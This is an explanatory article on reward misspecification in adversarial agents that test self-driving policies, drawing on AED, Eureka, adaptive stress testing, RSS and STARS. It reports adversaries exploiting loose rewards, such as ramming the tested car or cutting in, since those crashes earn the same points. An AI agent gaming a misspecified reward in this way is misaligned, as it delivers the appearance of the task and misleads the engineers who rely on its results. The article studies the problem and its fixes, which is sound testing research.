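# Reward misspecification in adversarial agents: why a reward for one failure type also pays for others

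## Adversarial driving agents, their rewards and the failures they look for

Adversarial testing finds weaknesses in an automated system by training a second system to make it fail. Here, the system being tested is a driving policy, the program that decides how a self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers place the car on a simulated road where a learning agent, the adversary, controls some of the other cars. The adversary receives points, called rewards, when things go badly for the tested car, and it learns by trial and error which manoeuvres bring the highest reward.

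The failures an adversary looks for depend on what earns it points. A reward meant for one kind of crash, such as the tested car moving left into an occupied lane, often gives points for other kinds too, and the adversary has no incentive to cause the intended kind rather than the others. Researchers call such a reward misspecified.

### Why random simulation finds so little

A competent driving policy seldom crashes, and any particular kind of crash is rarer still. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Only nine of the 64 were sideswipes, and only two were two-vehicle crashes in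 which a Waymo rear-ended another car, or one per 25 million miles. Examples do accumulate, but slowly, as Waymo drives more. It now reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

Simulation makes test miles inexpensive and harmless, but it doesn't make crashes more common. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows that estimating a failure probability p to within a relative error ε by randomly sampling ordinary traffic takes at least about 1/(pε²) runs. If each run is one mile and p is two crashes per 50 million miles, estimating p to within 10% takes about 2.5 billion simulated miles.

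Rarity makes learning harder as well as measurement. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that most driving data carry almost no information about dangerous events. Under their independence assumption, if one sample in a million is informative, a learning signal averaged over all the data has at least a million times the variance of one averaged over the informative samples alone.

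Instead of waiting for dangerous situations to arise by chance, engineers can train an adversary to create them through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested this on two neural networks, each of which drives a car that follows another along a straight highway and tries to stay two seconds behind. One network had learned by imitation, the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated tests. The researchers then put an adversary in the lead car. In 100,000 episodes, totalling more than 8,000 simulated hours, the adversaries caused 11,243 collisions, 11,227 with the imitation network and 16 with the other.

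The ordinary tests lasted ten hours and the adversarial tests 8,000, so comparing them shows little about the reinforcement-learning network. That network crashed 16 times in roughly 4,000 hours of adversarial testing, or about once every 250 hours, so a ten-hour test without a crash is unsurprising. The comparison is more informative for the imitation network, which crashed nearly three times an hour in adversarial testing after looking like the safer of the two in ordinary tests.

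### States, actions, rewards and returns

The lead-car experiment also illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A *state* is the description of the situation that the agent receives at one moment. For this adversary, it consists of four numbers: the follower's speed, the follower's acceleration, the relative speed of the two cars, and the time headway, which is the gap between them in seconds at the follower's current speed. An *action* is what the agent does next. Here, the adversary picks an acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared every 40 milliseconds. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Both cars have a policy, but training changes only the adversary's. The follower's policy stays fixed and is called the *tested policy*. A *trajectory*, τ, is the step-by-step record of states, actions and rewards in one simulated run.

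The *reward* r_t is the number that the agent receives at step t. Kuutti and colleagues set it to one divided by the headway, capped at 100. A headway of two seconds gives 0.5 per step and half a second gives 2, so the adversary's reward rises as it closes the gap. A per-step reward that guides learning in this way is called a *shaping term*, and here it is the whole reward. It has no term for collisions or for who is at fault in them.

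The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value in this experiment, a reward 100 steps (four seconds) away counts for about 37% of its face value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

The E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system in which a language model writes the rewards, gives the same objective to teams of two or three adversarial cars. The objective depends only on the average return, so it does not distinguish between a crash that the engineers wanted and one they did not if both earn the same return.

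Designers restrict what an adversary may do, as with the limits on acceleration above. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the central challenge in this kind of search is to find scenarios that expose failures and could still happen on a real road. A search can meet both requirements and still return a different kind of crash from the one the designers were looking for.

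### One highway scene, four crashes

Picture a tested car in the middle lane of a three-lane highway. A slower car is ahead, and adversaries drive in the lanes on either side. The next few seconds could go four ways:

- The tested car pulls left to overtake and hits an adversary that was already alongside.
- The tested car pulls right instead and hits the adversary on that side.
- The tested car stays in its lane, brakes too late and runs into the car ahead.
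- The tested car stays in its lane and drives sensibly, but an adversary cuts in so close that no braking could prevent the crash.

A *failure type* is a class of failures that testers want to distinguish from other failures. Qiu and colleagues work with three types: left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end crashes. If a tester writes a reward to elicit left-lane-change crashes, those crashes are the *intended type*. Right-lane-change and rear-end crashes are *neighbouring types* if they share enough features with the intended type to earn some of the reward.

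In all three of these types, the tested policy is responsible, so the crash is an *effective failure*, one that reveals a fault an engineer could fix. The cut-in is an *ineffective accident*, a crash that the adversary caused or that the tested policy could not have avoided. Blame is not always clear, for example when the adversary speeds up just as the tested car pulls out, so testers need explicit rules for assigning it. On real roads, most crashes involving a good driving policy seem to be ineffective accidents. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the primary contributor in only 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly in 5 more.

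A reward *captures* a failure type when trajectories of that type earn it, whether or not anyone intended this. Suppose a flawed reward for left-lane-change crashes pays 1 point for every step in which the gap between the two cars shrinks, and 50 points for a collision while *a car* is changing lanes. Assume no discounting, and that the gap shrinks for 10 steps before a crash in either lane change, 15 before the rear-end crash and 20 before the cut-in. The left-lane-change crash returns 60 points, and so does the right-lane-change crash, because no term depends on direction. The rear-end crash returns 15, all from the per-step shaping term. The cut-in returns 70, because the 50 points are also paid when the adversary is the car changing lanes, and the gap shrinks for longer.

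### What "misspecified" means

A reward is misspecified here when ranking trajectories by their return gives a different order from the tester's. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple check, which is to take two trajectories that people agree on how to rank and see whether the better one has the higher return. Knox and colleagues applied it to published rewards for driving agents, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate ranked the crash higher. Those rewards were for agents meant to drive well, but the check also works for an adversary if the tester's preferences replace the passenger's.

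Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the degree of agreement with a score that runs from −1, complete disagreement, to 1, complete agreement:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts the pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the pairs they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ the pairs that only the person ties. The tester in the highway scene prefers the left-lane-change crash to each of the other three. The invented reward ranks the rear-end crash below it (P = 1), ranks the cut-in above it (Q = 1) and ties the two lane changes (X₀ = 1), so the score is 0. If the slip is corrected so that the 50 points require the *tested* car to be moving *left*, the four returns become 60, 10, 15 and 20, and the score rises to 1. The reward still gives the unwanted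 crashes small returns through the shaping term, but it now ranks them all below the intended one.

It is less certain that such a score helps people in practice. In a study of 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that access to the score led to a 41% higher success rate in choosing rewards that produced good policies, but the group was small and the task was a toy problem, not driving.

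An adversary can also produce the wrong crashes, or none, because it has learned badly. That problem needs a different repair, and return distinguishes the two cases. Under the uncorrected reward, an adversary that cuts in on every run collects 70, while the intended crash would bring 60. It has learned well, and more training would only make it better at cutting in. An adversary that collects 12 has either failed to learn or faces a tested policy with no such weakness to exploit. Something similar happened to Kuutti and colleagues. With the lead car held to between 17 and 30 metres per second, no adversary made the reinforcement-learning network crash, and the headway stayed near two seconds. Returns were low, so those runs are not evidence of a misspecified reward.

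Researchers often don't report the return their driving agents earn, so readers cannot easily tell how much of the bad driving came from the reward and how much from the learner. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers with shaped rewards and found that only three reported return.

### A table of intended and obtained types

You can check which failures a reward captures by training an adversary on it, sorting the resulting crashes by type, and comparing them with the type the reward was meant for. The numbers below are invented, and each row shows 100 crashes from one adversary.

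| Reward for | Left lane change | Right lane change | Rear-end | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 45 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Right lane change | 25 | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Rear-end | 5 | 5 | 30 | 60 |

In the row for left-lane-change crashes, the reward produced its intended type in 45 of 100 cases, an intended share of 45%. The other 55% leaked, with 25 points going to neighbouring types and 30 to ineffective accidents. A right-lane-change crash still exposes a real weakness of the tested policy, though not the intended one, whereas an ineffective accident such as a cut-in does not. A measured row, from Qiu and colleagues, had 36.67% left-lane-change crashes, 1.00% rear-end collisions and 62.33% ineffective accidents.

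The intended share also depends on the denominator. Excluding the ineffective accidents raises the top row's share to 45 out of 70, or 64%. If the denominator is every simulated run, including those without a crash, and the adversary needed 500 runs to produce its 100 crashes, the share drops to 45 out of 500, or 9%. Papers report different versions of this figure, which are not interchangeable.

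### What capture does to testing

Suppose the testers train several adversaries in parallel and, to avoid watching 300 videos, file each crash under the reward that produced it. The left-lane-change folder then holds 100 crashes, but only 45 of them are left-lane-change crashes. Another 30 left-lane-change crashes are in the other two folders. An engineer who uses the left-lane-change folder to study what goes wrong when the tested car moves left would miss those 30 and include 55 crashes of other types.

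Testers can also overestimate their coverage, because three full folders look like three thoroughly explored weaknesses even if one holds no examples of the failure it is named for. If the adversary had found 30 more cut-ins instead of the 30 rear-end crashes in the table, the rear-end folder would be just as full, and the testers would report that they had examined rear-end crashes without having seen one.

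In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) searched for collisions between a simulated car and pedestrians at a crosswalk, and counted any collision as a success. In two of their three scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, and they concede that such crashes give the designer no insight into how to improve the car. The other scenario exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. They suggest extending its sensing beyond the kerb.

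Engineers can also use the crashes to train the tested policy, but ineffective accidents may then do harm. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), citing earlier work, states that training on scenarios no driver could survive undermines learning and severely degrades task completion and efficiency in normal traffic. The evidence that mislabeled effective failures do harm is more inferential. Practicing right lane changes might not fix a fault in left ones, and engineers could assume from the folder's label that the fault had been addressed. *SPHINX* (2026) similarly argues that generated scenarios should be based on evidence of how the particular policy fails, not on variety alone.

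Kuutti and colleagues examined the crashes of their imitation network and found a specific fault. The network kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was braking and the gap was closing fast.

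## A left-lane-change reward written by a language model, and what it caught

The lead-car adversary learned from a single formula that didn't specify a type of crash. In AED, a language model writes the reward from a description of one type, such as a collision during a left lane change. Qiu and colleagues classified the crashes that one such reward produced and published the share of each type, which makes AED the clearest documented case of which crashes result from a reward meant for one type.

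### Eureka and In-Context Preference Learning

AED builds on two earlier methods for getting a language model to write rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a description of a task, and asked for a reward function as runnable code. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates per round. Eureka trained a separate robot policy on each candidate and used a fixed task score to pick the best one. GPT-4 then received that reward, with a log of how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Over five separate runs of five rounds each, the best rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

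Eureka's search can only be as good as its fixed score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this score may not match what people want, and may not exist for open-ended tasks. In one experiment, they replaced it with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid was running. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best original reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its steadier gait.

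*In-Context Preference Learning* (ICPL; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed score with a person's choices. In each round, the language model writes six rewards, and a person watches a video of the agent trained on each one and picks the best and the worst. The model uses both choices to write the next six. Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the best of the five rounds' winners takes four more, for a total of 49. Older methods that learn a reward from such comparisons without a language model typically need thousands.

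One of Yu and colleagues' tasks was to make a humanoid jump like a person. The most common result was what they call a "leg-lift jump", in which the humanoid raises one leg and then pushes off with the other. The volunteer rejected this jump, although it would have counted as a success under a score based on height because the humanoid does leave the ground. In the first round, the volunteer chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and jumping much as a person does. Of 20 other viewers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one obtained without feedback.

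A reward for height would also have rewarded the leg-lift jump, just as a reward for crashes also rewards cut-ins. The volunteer could correct the problem because the difference was easy to see on video. Yu and colleagues left out another task, in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers could not tell from a video whether it had obeyed. Blame for a crash may be harder to judge from video than the jump but easier than the dog's obedience. Anyone can see that two cars touched, but it is harder to see whether the tested car had room when it began to move.

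### From a crash description to six rewards

In AED, a language model (GPT-4o) writes both the crash description and the reward. For each failure type, it writes a summary, concrete examples, reasons the tested car would be responsible, and criteria for deciding which crashes belong to the type. It then writes six reward functions that run without errors, based on this text and information about the simulator, including what the adversaries can observe and do and which variables and functions a reward can use.

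In the published case, the rewards were meant to produce left-lane-change crashes on a simulated highway. D3QN, a neural network that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, controlled the tested car against three adversarial cars. Qiu and colleagues trained adversaries on each of the six rewards and recorded videos of the accidents. A person then chose the reward whose videos had the highest proportion of left-lane-change crashes in which the tested car was at fault.

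Having a person choose the reward is an important safeguard. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a language model also writes rewards for an adversary, but a second language model picks the best one from training statistics such as the success rate. That suits the paper's goal of making an opponent perform badly in any way at all. It would work much less well for a tester who wants left-lane-change crashes. A reward that led the adversary to cut in on every run could have a perfect success rate, but a person who watched the videos would reject it.

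The person can choose only among the rewards offered, so if all six capture unwanted crashes, the best one will too. AED allows further rounds in which the model refines the chosen reward, but the published case describes only one choice among six.

### What the chosen reward checked

The winning reward had three kinds of check:

- The tested car must have been making a left lane change before the collision.
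- The adversaries must keep their steering and acceleration within limits, which discourages aggressive driving.
- The collision must be attributable to the tested policy.

In principle, these checks exclude every unwanted crash in the highway scene described earlier. A crash during a right lane change fails the manoeuvre check, as does a rear-end crash in which the tested car stayed in its lane. A cut-in fails the fault check and may also exceed the steering limits.

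Qiu and colleagues still warn that rewards written this way are often imperfect. In their example, a reward for left lane changes also captures right lane changes and crashes in which an adversary mistakenly cuts in.

### What the adversaries produced

Of the trajectories collected after training on the chosen reward, 36.67% were left-lane-change accidents, 1.00% were rear-end collisions and 62.33% were ineffective accidents. The smallest sample that fits these percentages is 300 trajectories, divided into 110, 3 and 187. The paper's main results table gives a lower rate of left-lane-change crashes in the same setting, 32.22% of simulation runs, with no explanation of the difference.

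Fewer than half of the crashes under this reward were the intended type, but hardly any of the others were another named type. There were about 62 ineffective accidents, meaning crashes that were not the tested car's fault, for every rear-end collision, and the breakdown lists no right-lane-change crashes. Excluding the ineffective accidents, 97% of the crashes were the intended type. Half of the paper's warning therefore came true in this case, since the reward led to many ineffective accidents but not to confusion between left and right lane changes.

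The absence of right-lane-change crashes is weak evidence that the left-lane-change reward was well specified. Even with a reward the language model wrote specifically for right-lane-change crashes, three adversaries produced them against this policy in only 11.11% of runs, so an adversary trained on a poorly specified left-lane-change reward might also have found few. The near-absence of rear-end crashes is stronger evidence. A reward written for rear-end crashes produced them in 36.11% of runs, so the policy was clearly vulnerable to them. The left-lane-change reward's check on the manoeuvre is probably part of the reason it produced so few.

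The paper also reports the 187 ineffective accidents as a single percentage, without dividing them further. Some may have been cut-ins, and others may have happened while the tested car was moving left, right or not at all.

The original reward is more likely to be at fault than the adversaries' learning, but the evidence for this is indirect. The returns would help to settle the question, as the previous section explained, but the paper does not give them. When Qiu and colleagues added a second reward, learned from examples of wanted and unwanted crashes, and trained again, the share of effective left-lane-change accidents rose to 88.89%. The policy therefore had the weakness, and adversaries could learn to exploit it when the reward favored it more clearly. However, a reward can also rank crashes correctly and still fail because it is hard to learn from.

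These results come from one reward, tested against one driving policy in one simulator. The person chose that reward for its high share of effective left-lane-change crashes, so the other five presumably had lower shares. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might write stricter checks.

### How coded checks let in other crashes

A simulator records positions, speeds, headings and contacts. It has no variable for "changing lanes because of a bad decision" or "responsible for the crash", so whoever writes the reward, whether a person or a language model, must use measurable substitutes. Each substitute can also match crashes the writer didn't mean to reward.

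The following reward is an invented example of how this happens, not AED's code. It is meant to give 100 points for a left-lane-change crash that is the tested car's fault. The variable *y* is the tested car's sideways position in metres, increasing to the left.

```
def reward(run):
    if not run.collision:
        return 0
    t = run.impact_time
    changed_lane = abs(run.y(t) - run.y(t - 10)) > 1.0
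    at_fault = run.front_of_tested_car_made_contact
    return 100 if changed_lane and at_fault else 0
```

The reward counts the tested car as having changed lanes if it is more than a metre to the side of where it was ten seconds before the impact, and as being at fault if its front, including the front corners, made contact. In the intended crash, the tested car moves 1.8 metres to the left in the last two seconds, and its front left corner strikes an adversary that was already there. This meets both conditions, so the reward is 100.

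Now consider three crashes that the tester did not want.

The tested car changes lanes to the right, moving 1.8 metres in the last two seconds, and strikes an adversary with its front right corner. Its sideways position has changed by −1.8 metres, but `abs` removes the minus sign, so the reward is 100.

**Late braking.** The tested car moves one lane (3.6 metres) to the left and completes the lane change six seconds before the crash. It then drives straight ahead. When the car in front slows down, the tested car brakes too late and hits it. The lane change has nothing to do with the crash, but it falls within the ten-second window, so the reward is 100.

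In one cut-in, the tested car is 1.8 metres into a move towards an empty left lane when an adversary swerves in just ahead of it from the lane beyond and brakes. No driver could have stopped in time. The front of the tested car hits the back of the adversary, so the code counts the tested car as at fault and returns a reward of 100. The code decides fault by which car's front made contact, but the tester wanted to know which car caused the crash.

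All four crashes earn the same, so the adversary will probably settle on whichever is easiest to bring about.

Each flaw can be fixed separately. Removing `abs` restores the direction of the lane change, and shortening the window from ten seconds to two excludes the old lane change. To determine fault, the code can check whether an adversary was already in the left lane, close enough to be hit, when the tested car began changing lanes. The table shows the reward for each crash, with the fixes added cumulatively from left to right.

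| Crash | As written | Direction restored | Window cut to 2 s | Fault judged at start of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane change (intended) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right lane change | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late braking | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-in | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Every repair except the first has drawbacks. With a two-second window, a car that drifts left at 0.4 metres per second covers 0.8 metres, which is below the threshold, so the reward now misses a slow but real left-lane-change crash. Lowering the threshold would include that crash, but it would also include small movements within a lane. The new fault check needs information from the start of the manoeuvre, so a reward that uses only current positions and speeds cannot apply it unless the simulator stores the earlier ones. The check can also assign fault wrongly. If the adversary was in the left lane when the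 tested car began to move, but then accelerated sharply to close the gap, the check would still put the tested car at fault.

Limits on the adversaries' driving help only partly with cut-ins, because an adversary can change lanes with gentle steering and no braking and still leave the tested car little time to react. If the adversary ends up five metres ahead and the tested car is travelling five metres per second faster, the tested car has one second to react.

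AED's results look most like the third of these faults, a fault check that an adversary can satisfy without the tested car being to blame. Such a check would produce ineffective accidents, and AED produced many of them. A missing direction check would have let in right lane changes, and a long window would have let in rear-end crashes, but AED produced none of the former and very few of the latter. This is an inference from the pattern of crashes, and a shaping term that rewarded the adversaries for getting close to the tested car could have had much the same effect.

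### When one crash belongs to two types

Better code cannot remove all of the overlap, because the categories themselves overlap. "Left lane change" describes what the tested car was doing, while "rear-end" describes how the cars collided. If a car pulls into the left lane and hits the back of a slower one, the crash fits both categories. In the late-braking example, the car drove straight for six seconds after the lane change, so it was easy to dismiss the lane change as the cause. If it had driven straight for only one second, many testers would blame the lane change.

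Road-safety researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained adversarial agents. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) wrote *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to replace two older lists of crash types. General Motors developed one of those lists, which has 44 entries. It has separate entries for left and right lane changes, and another called "Lane Change, Rear", in which a driver moves in front of an approaching car, which then hits them from behind.

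The same list has an entry called "Avoidance, Rear", in which a driver in the kerb lane sees traffic slowing, moves to the inside lane to get around it, and runs into the back of a car stopped there. On an American road, this is both a left lane change and a rear-end crash, so a reward for either could reasonably apply to it. General Motors filed it separately from both left and right lane changes.

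The other list, from the US Department of Transportation, has one group for lane-change crashes and another for rear-end crashes. The rear-end group includes crashes in which either the following car or the lead car was changing lanes.

Najm and colleagues designed their replacement, which has 37 scenarios, so that each crash counts only once. They go through the scenarios in a fixed order and remove the crashes that match each one before moving on to the next. Scenarios defined by a contributing factor, such as losing control of the car or running a red light, come early. If a speeding driver loses control, the crash counts as a loss of control whether the car then leaves the road, hits the car in front or sideswipes one in the next lane. They reason that a safety system that detects the excessive speed or the coming loss of control could prevent all three.

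A tester could use this method by checking each crash for a lane change first and counting it as rear-end only if there was no lane change. Every crash would then have one label, but the totals would partly depend on the order of the checks. Checking for rear-end contact first would move some crashes from the lane-change count to the rear-end count, even though the cars had driven the same way.

The typology is less useful for telling left from right, because its scenario for vehicles changing lanes covers both directions. That scenario accounted for about 338,000 police-reported crashes in the United States in 2004, and the cars changing lanes or passing were as likely to be moving right as left. Ignoring direction is sensible in national statistics, but in a reward meant for left lane changes it would repeat the mistake that `abs` introduced above. The typology also has a separate scenario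 for a following vehicle making a manoeuvre, which can include changing lanes, so some lane changes that end in rear-end contact probably fall outside the lane-change scenario. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019), later work for the same agency, uses even coarser categories, with nine groups of scenarios covering 89% of police-reported crashes.

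ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), is more helpful on blame. It sets out a process for testing automated driving on limited-access highways, the kind of road in the AED case. One of its example safety objectives is that the system should prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could have prevented. By that benchmark, the impossible cut-in would not count against the tested car. The cut-in can still be hazardous under the standard, which defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated system prevents it. The benchmark can be used to judge whether the crash reveals a fault in the car, but not to classify it as a left-lane-change or rear-end crash.

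AED's figure of 1.00% for rear-end collisions therefore depends partly on how the testers labelled crashes that fit both types. If they counted a left lane change into the back of a slower car as a left-lane-change accident, some of the 110 successes could also have counted as rear-end collisions. The number of ineffective accidents, 187, depends instead on how the testers assigned blame.

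## Rewards that count any collision, and rules that assign blame

Many adversarial rewards, unlike AED's, count any collision, regardless of fault. This is probably the most common reason that rewards include failures nobody was looking for. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to narrow which collisions count, each with its own rule for deciding when the tested car is to blame.

### The likeliest collision

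Adaptive stress testing began as a way to test systems that keep aircraft from colliding. The tester supplies a simulator and a set of states, E, that count as failures. A search algorithm then looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in E. Koren and colleagues adapted the method to cars in the crosswalk experiment described earlier. Their adversary controls how the pedestrians accelerate, and it also adds errors to the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. At each step the adversary receives one of three rewards:

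- 0 if the state is in E
- −log(1 + M) if there has been no failure yet and time remains, where M measures how far the adversary's action departs from normal behaviour
- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance if time runs out without a failure, where the distance is between the car and the closest pedestrian

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to rarer kinds of deviation. The average pedestrian in the model holds a steady course, so the reward penalizes the adversary more for swerving than for walking straight ahead. The distance in the last line guides learning by penalizing a near miss less than a wide one.

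No reward is above zero, so the adversary does best when it causes a collision with as little odd behaviour as possible. The reward therefore works partly as a rule about blame, because a pedestrian who turns and walks into a car is behaving less normally than one who crosses the road. The results from Koren and colleagues' reinforcement learning search fit this. The two crashes that were the pedestrian's fault returned −62 and −52, while the one that was the car's fault returned −1.7, because the pedestrian only had to keep walking.

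However, the adversary could not swap one crash for another, because each search began from a fixed starting position. In the scenes that returned −62 and −52, it could choose only between a strange collision and no collision, and −62 is far better than −10,000. Koren and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which found an even stranger crash in the first scene, in which the pedestrian almost stops and then angles hard into the car. That crash returned −131, which is still a success under this reward.

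Koren and colleagues attribute the problem to E including any collision, and propose limiting it to collisions for which the car is responsible. The search algorithm could stay the same, but the simulator would need a formal definition of responsibility, which they left to future work.

### Safe distances and proper responses

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) takes its definition of blame from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors published in 2017. If every road user followed the rules, no collisions would occur. Under RSS, a collision is the fault of whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous.

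The rules start from a safe distance. Suppose one car follows another. The safe distance is the gap that prevents a crash even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the follower speeds up for the whole of its response time and then brakes only as hard as the rules require:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / 2b_min − v₂² / 2b_max

Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ the speed of the car ahead, ρ the follower's response time and a the maximum acceleration the rules allow. The follower must brake at b_min or harder, and the car ahead can brake at up to b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

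Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay, and set both braking rates to 0.7 g. With those settings, a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour needs about 9 metres to stop for a pedestrian. With a response time of half a second, it would need about 16 metres. They warn that industrial users should choose these numbers carefully, because the choice affects which failures the search finds.

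A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the car's required response depends on which became too short last. If the pedestrian was already close to the car's path and the gap ahead has just become unsafe, the car must brake. If the car was already close to the crosswalk and the pedestrian has just come in from the side, the car must stop moving sideways. A car driving straight already meets this second requirement. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, and the car counts as having behaved properly.

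These rules require nothing of the car before the situation becomes dangerous. Koren and colleagues tested a car that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Under the RSS rules, that car might escape blame if it was already within 9 metres of the pedestrian when the pedestrian came too close from the side, even if a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

To build RSS into the search, Corso and colleagues calculate f_imp, the fraction of time steps in a run at which the car responded improperly. They then redefine the failure event:

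E_RSS = collisions in which f_imp > f_crit

The tester can set the threshold f_crit to any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Corso and colleagues also replace the distance in the final penalty with f_imp, to steer the search towards runs in which the car drives badly. As printed, the formula subtracts 1,000 × f_imp, so an unsuccessful run would score worse the more improperly the car drove. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because their explanation of the term implies the opposite sign and the results moved in the intended direction.

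One adversary was trained on each reward, in a scene with a single pedestrian, and each was run 1,000 times. With the original reward, the most common type of collision was not the car's fault, and far fewer collisions were. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and for more than 25% of the run in most of them.

This is good evidence that the search can follow a narrower definition of failure, but weaker evidence that the definition is right, because the reward encouraged f_imp and the researchers also used it to measure success. They did not compare how RSS assigned blame with human judgments. One of their examples is debatable. Corso and colleagues say the car is clearly to blame when it fails to stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it, but they attribute the failure to sensor noise, which the adversary controls. RSS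 assigns blame based only on how the car moved, so an engineer who relied on that result alone might look for a fault in the braking rules when the weakness was in how the car handles bad measurements.

### Paying only the adversaries that contributed

When several adversaries surround the tested car, the designer must also decide which of them to reward. If all of them receive the same reward after a crash, an adversary that was far away at the time learns to repeat whatever it was doing. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) rewards only the adversaries that helped to cause the failure.

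Wachi's method identifies the adversaries that contributed to a failure by rerunning the simulation with fewer of them. It first runs each adversary alone and counts it as a contributor if the tested car still fails. It then tries the remaining adversaries in pairs, and so on up to a chosen group size. With three adversaries and a maximum group size of two, this takes at most six reruns. The method then divides the reward among the contributors according to how close each came to the tested car, and gives each one most of its share for the steps at which it was closest.

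An adversary that rams the tested car also counts as a contributor, so this procedure does not determine who was to blame. Wachi addresses ramming separately by giving each adversary a *personal reward* for driving normally. In the driving experiment, adversaries earn this reward by keeping to a planned route and making good time, and they risk losing it if they crash.

In a test with one adversary on a simulated coastal road, an adversary trained without the personal reward made the tested car fail in 98.0% of 1,000 runs, but it also failed in 98.0% of them because it had learned to drive into the tested car. With Wachi's full method, the tested car failed in 78.1% of runs and the adversary in only 2.8%.

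It is harder to tell how much of this came from identifying the contributors. With two adversaries, adding that step to a simpler version of the method raised the tested car's failure rate from 56.7% to 69.2%. But it also raised the rate from 42.3% to 65.6% with one adversary, when there was no other adversary to share the reward with, so some of the gain must have another source. The reruns may have filtered out failures that happened by chance, or the training runs may have differed.

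Judging by the 2.8% figure, the method also seems to miss an important kind of failure, in which the tested car runs into the back of an adversary. If Wachi counts such a crash as a failure for both cars, they hit each other in at most 2.8% of runs, so the tested car must nearly always have failed in some other way. In the paper's illustration, it hits a rock while the adversary touches nothing. The adversary's goal also included making the tested car arrive very late, and the published failure rates do not separate late arrivals from crashes.

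An adversary can also drive unfairly without colliding with anything, since a car can force another off the road without touching it. *KG-ASG* (2026), a method for generating crash scenarios, lets at most one adversary collide with the tested car and requires the supporting cars to avoid contact. These rules make it clear which adversary was involved in a crash, but the tested car may still have had no way to avoid the crash. Researchers are still working on this problem, including Xiao, Yan and colleagues in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

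### Why one lane change makes a crash unprofitable

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* that Wachi's personal reward is too restrictive because it rules out many failures for which the tested car is responsible. The low rate of crashes between the two cars is consistent with this.

Their own system, STARS, has no personal reward. It uses what they call the Hazard Arbitration Reward, which has two parts:

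- The adversary receives 10 if the tested car has a collision.
- The adversary loses 10.5 whenever it accelerates or brakes beyond a set limit, or changes lanes.

An adversary that causes a crash by cutting in receives a penalty of 10.5 for the lane change and a reward of 10 for the crash, so its undiscounted return is −0.5. It would do better to stay in its lane and cause no crash, for a return of 0. Discounting strengthens the effect because the penalty comes before the reward. If the crash happens 20 steps after the lane change and the discount factor is 0.99, the reward is worth only 8.2 when the adversary changes lanes, and the return from that point is −2.3. An adversary can get the full 10 points only by causing a crash while staying in its lane and driving gently.

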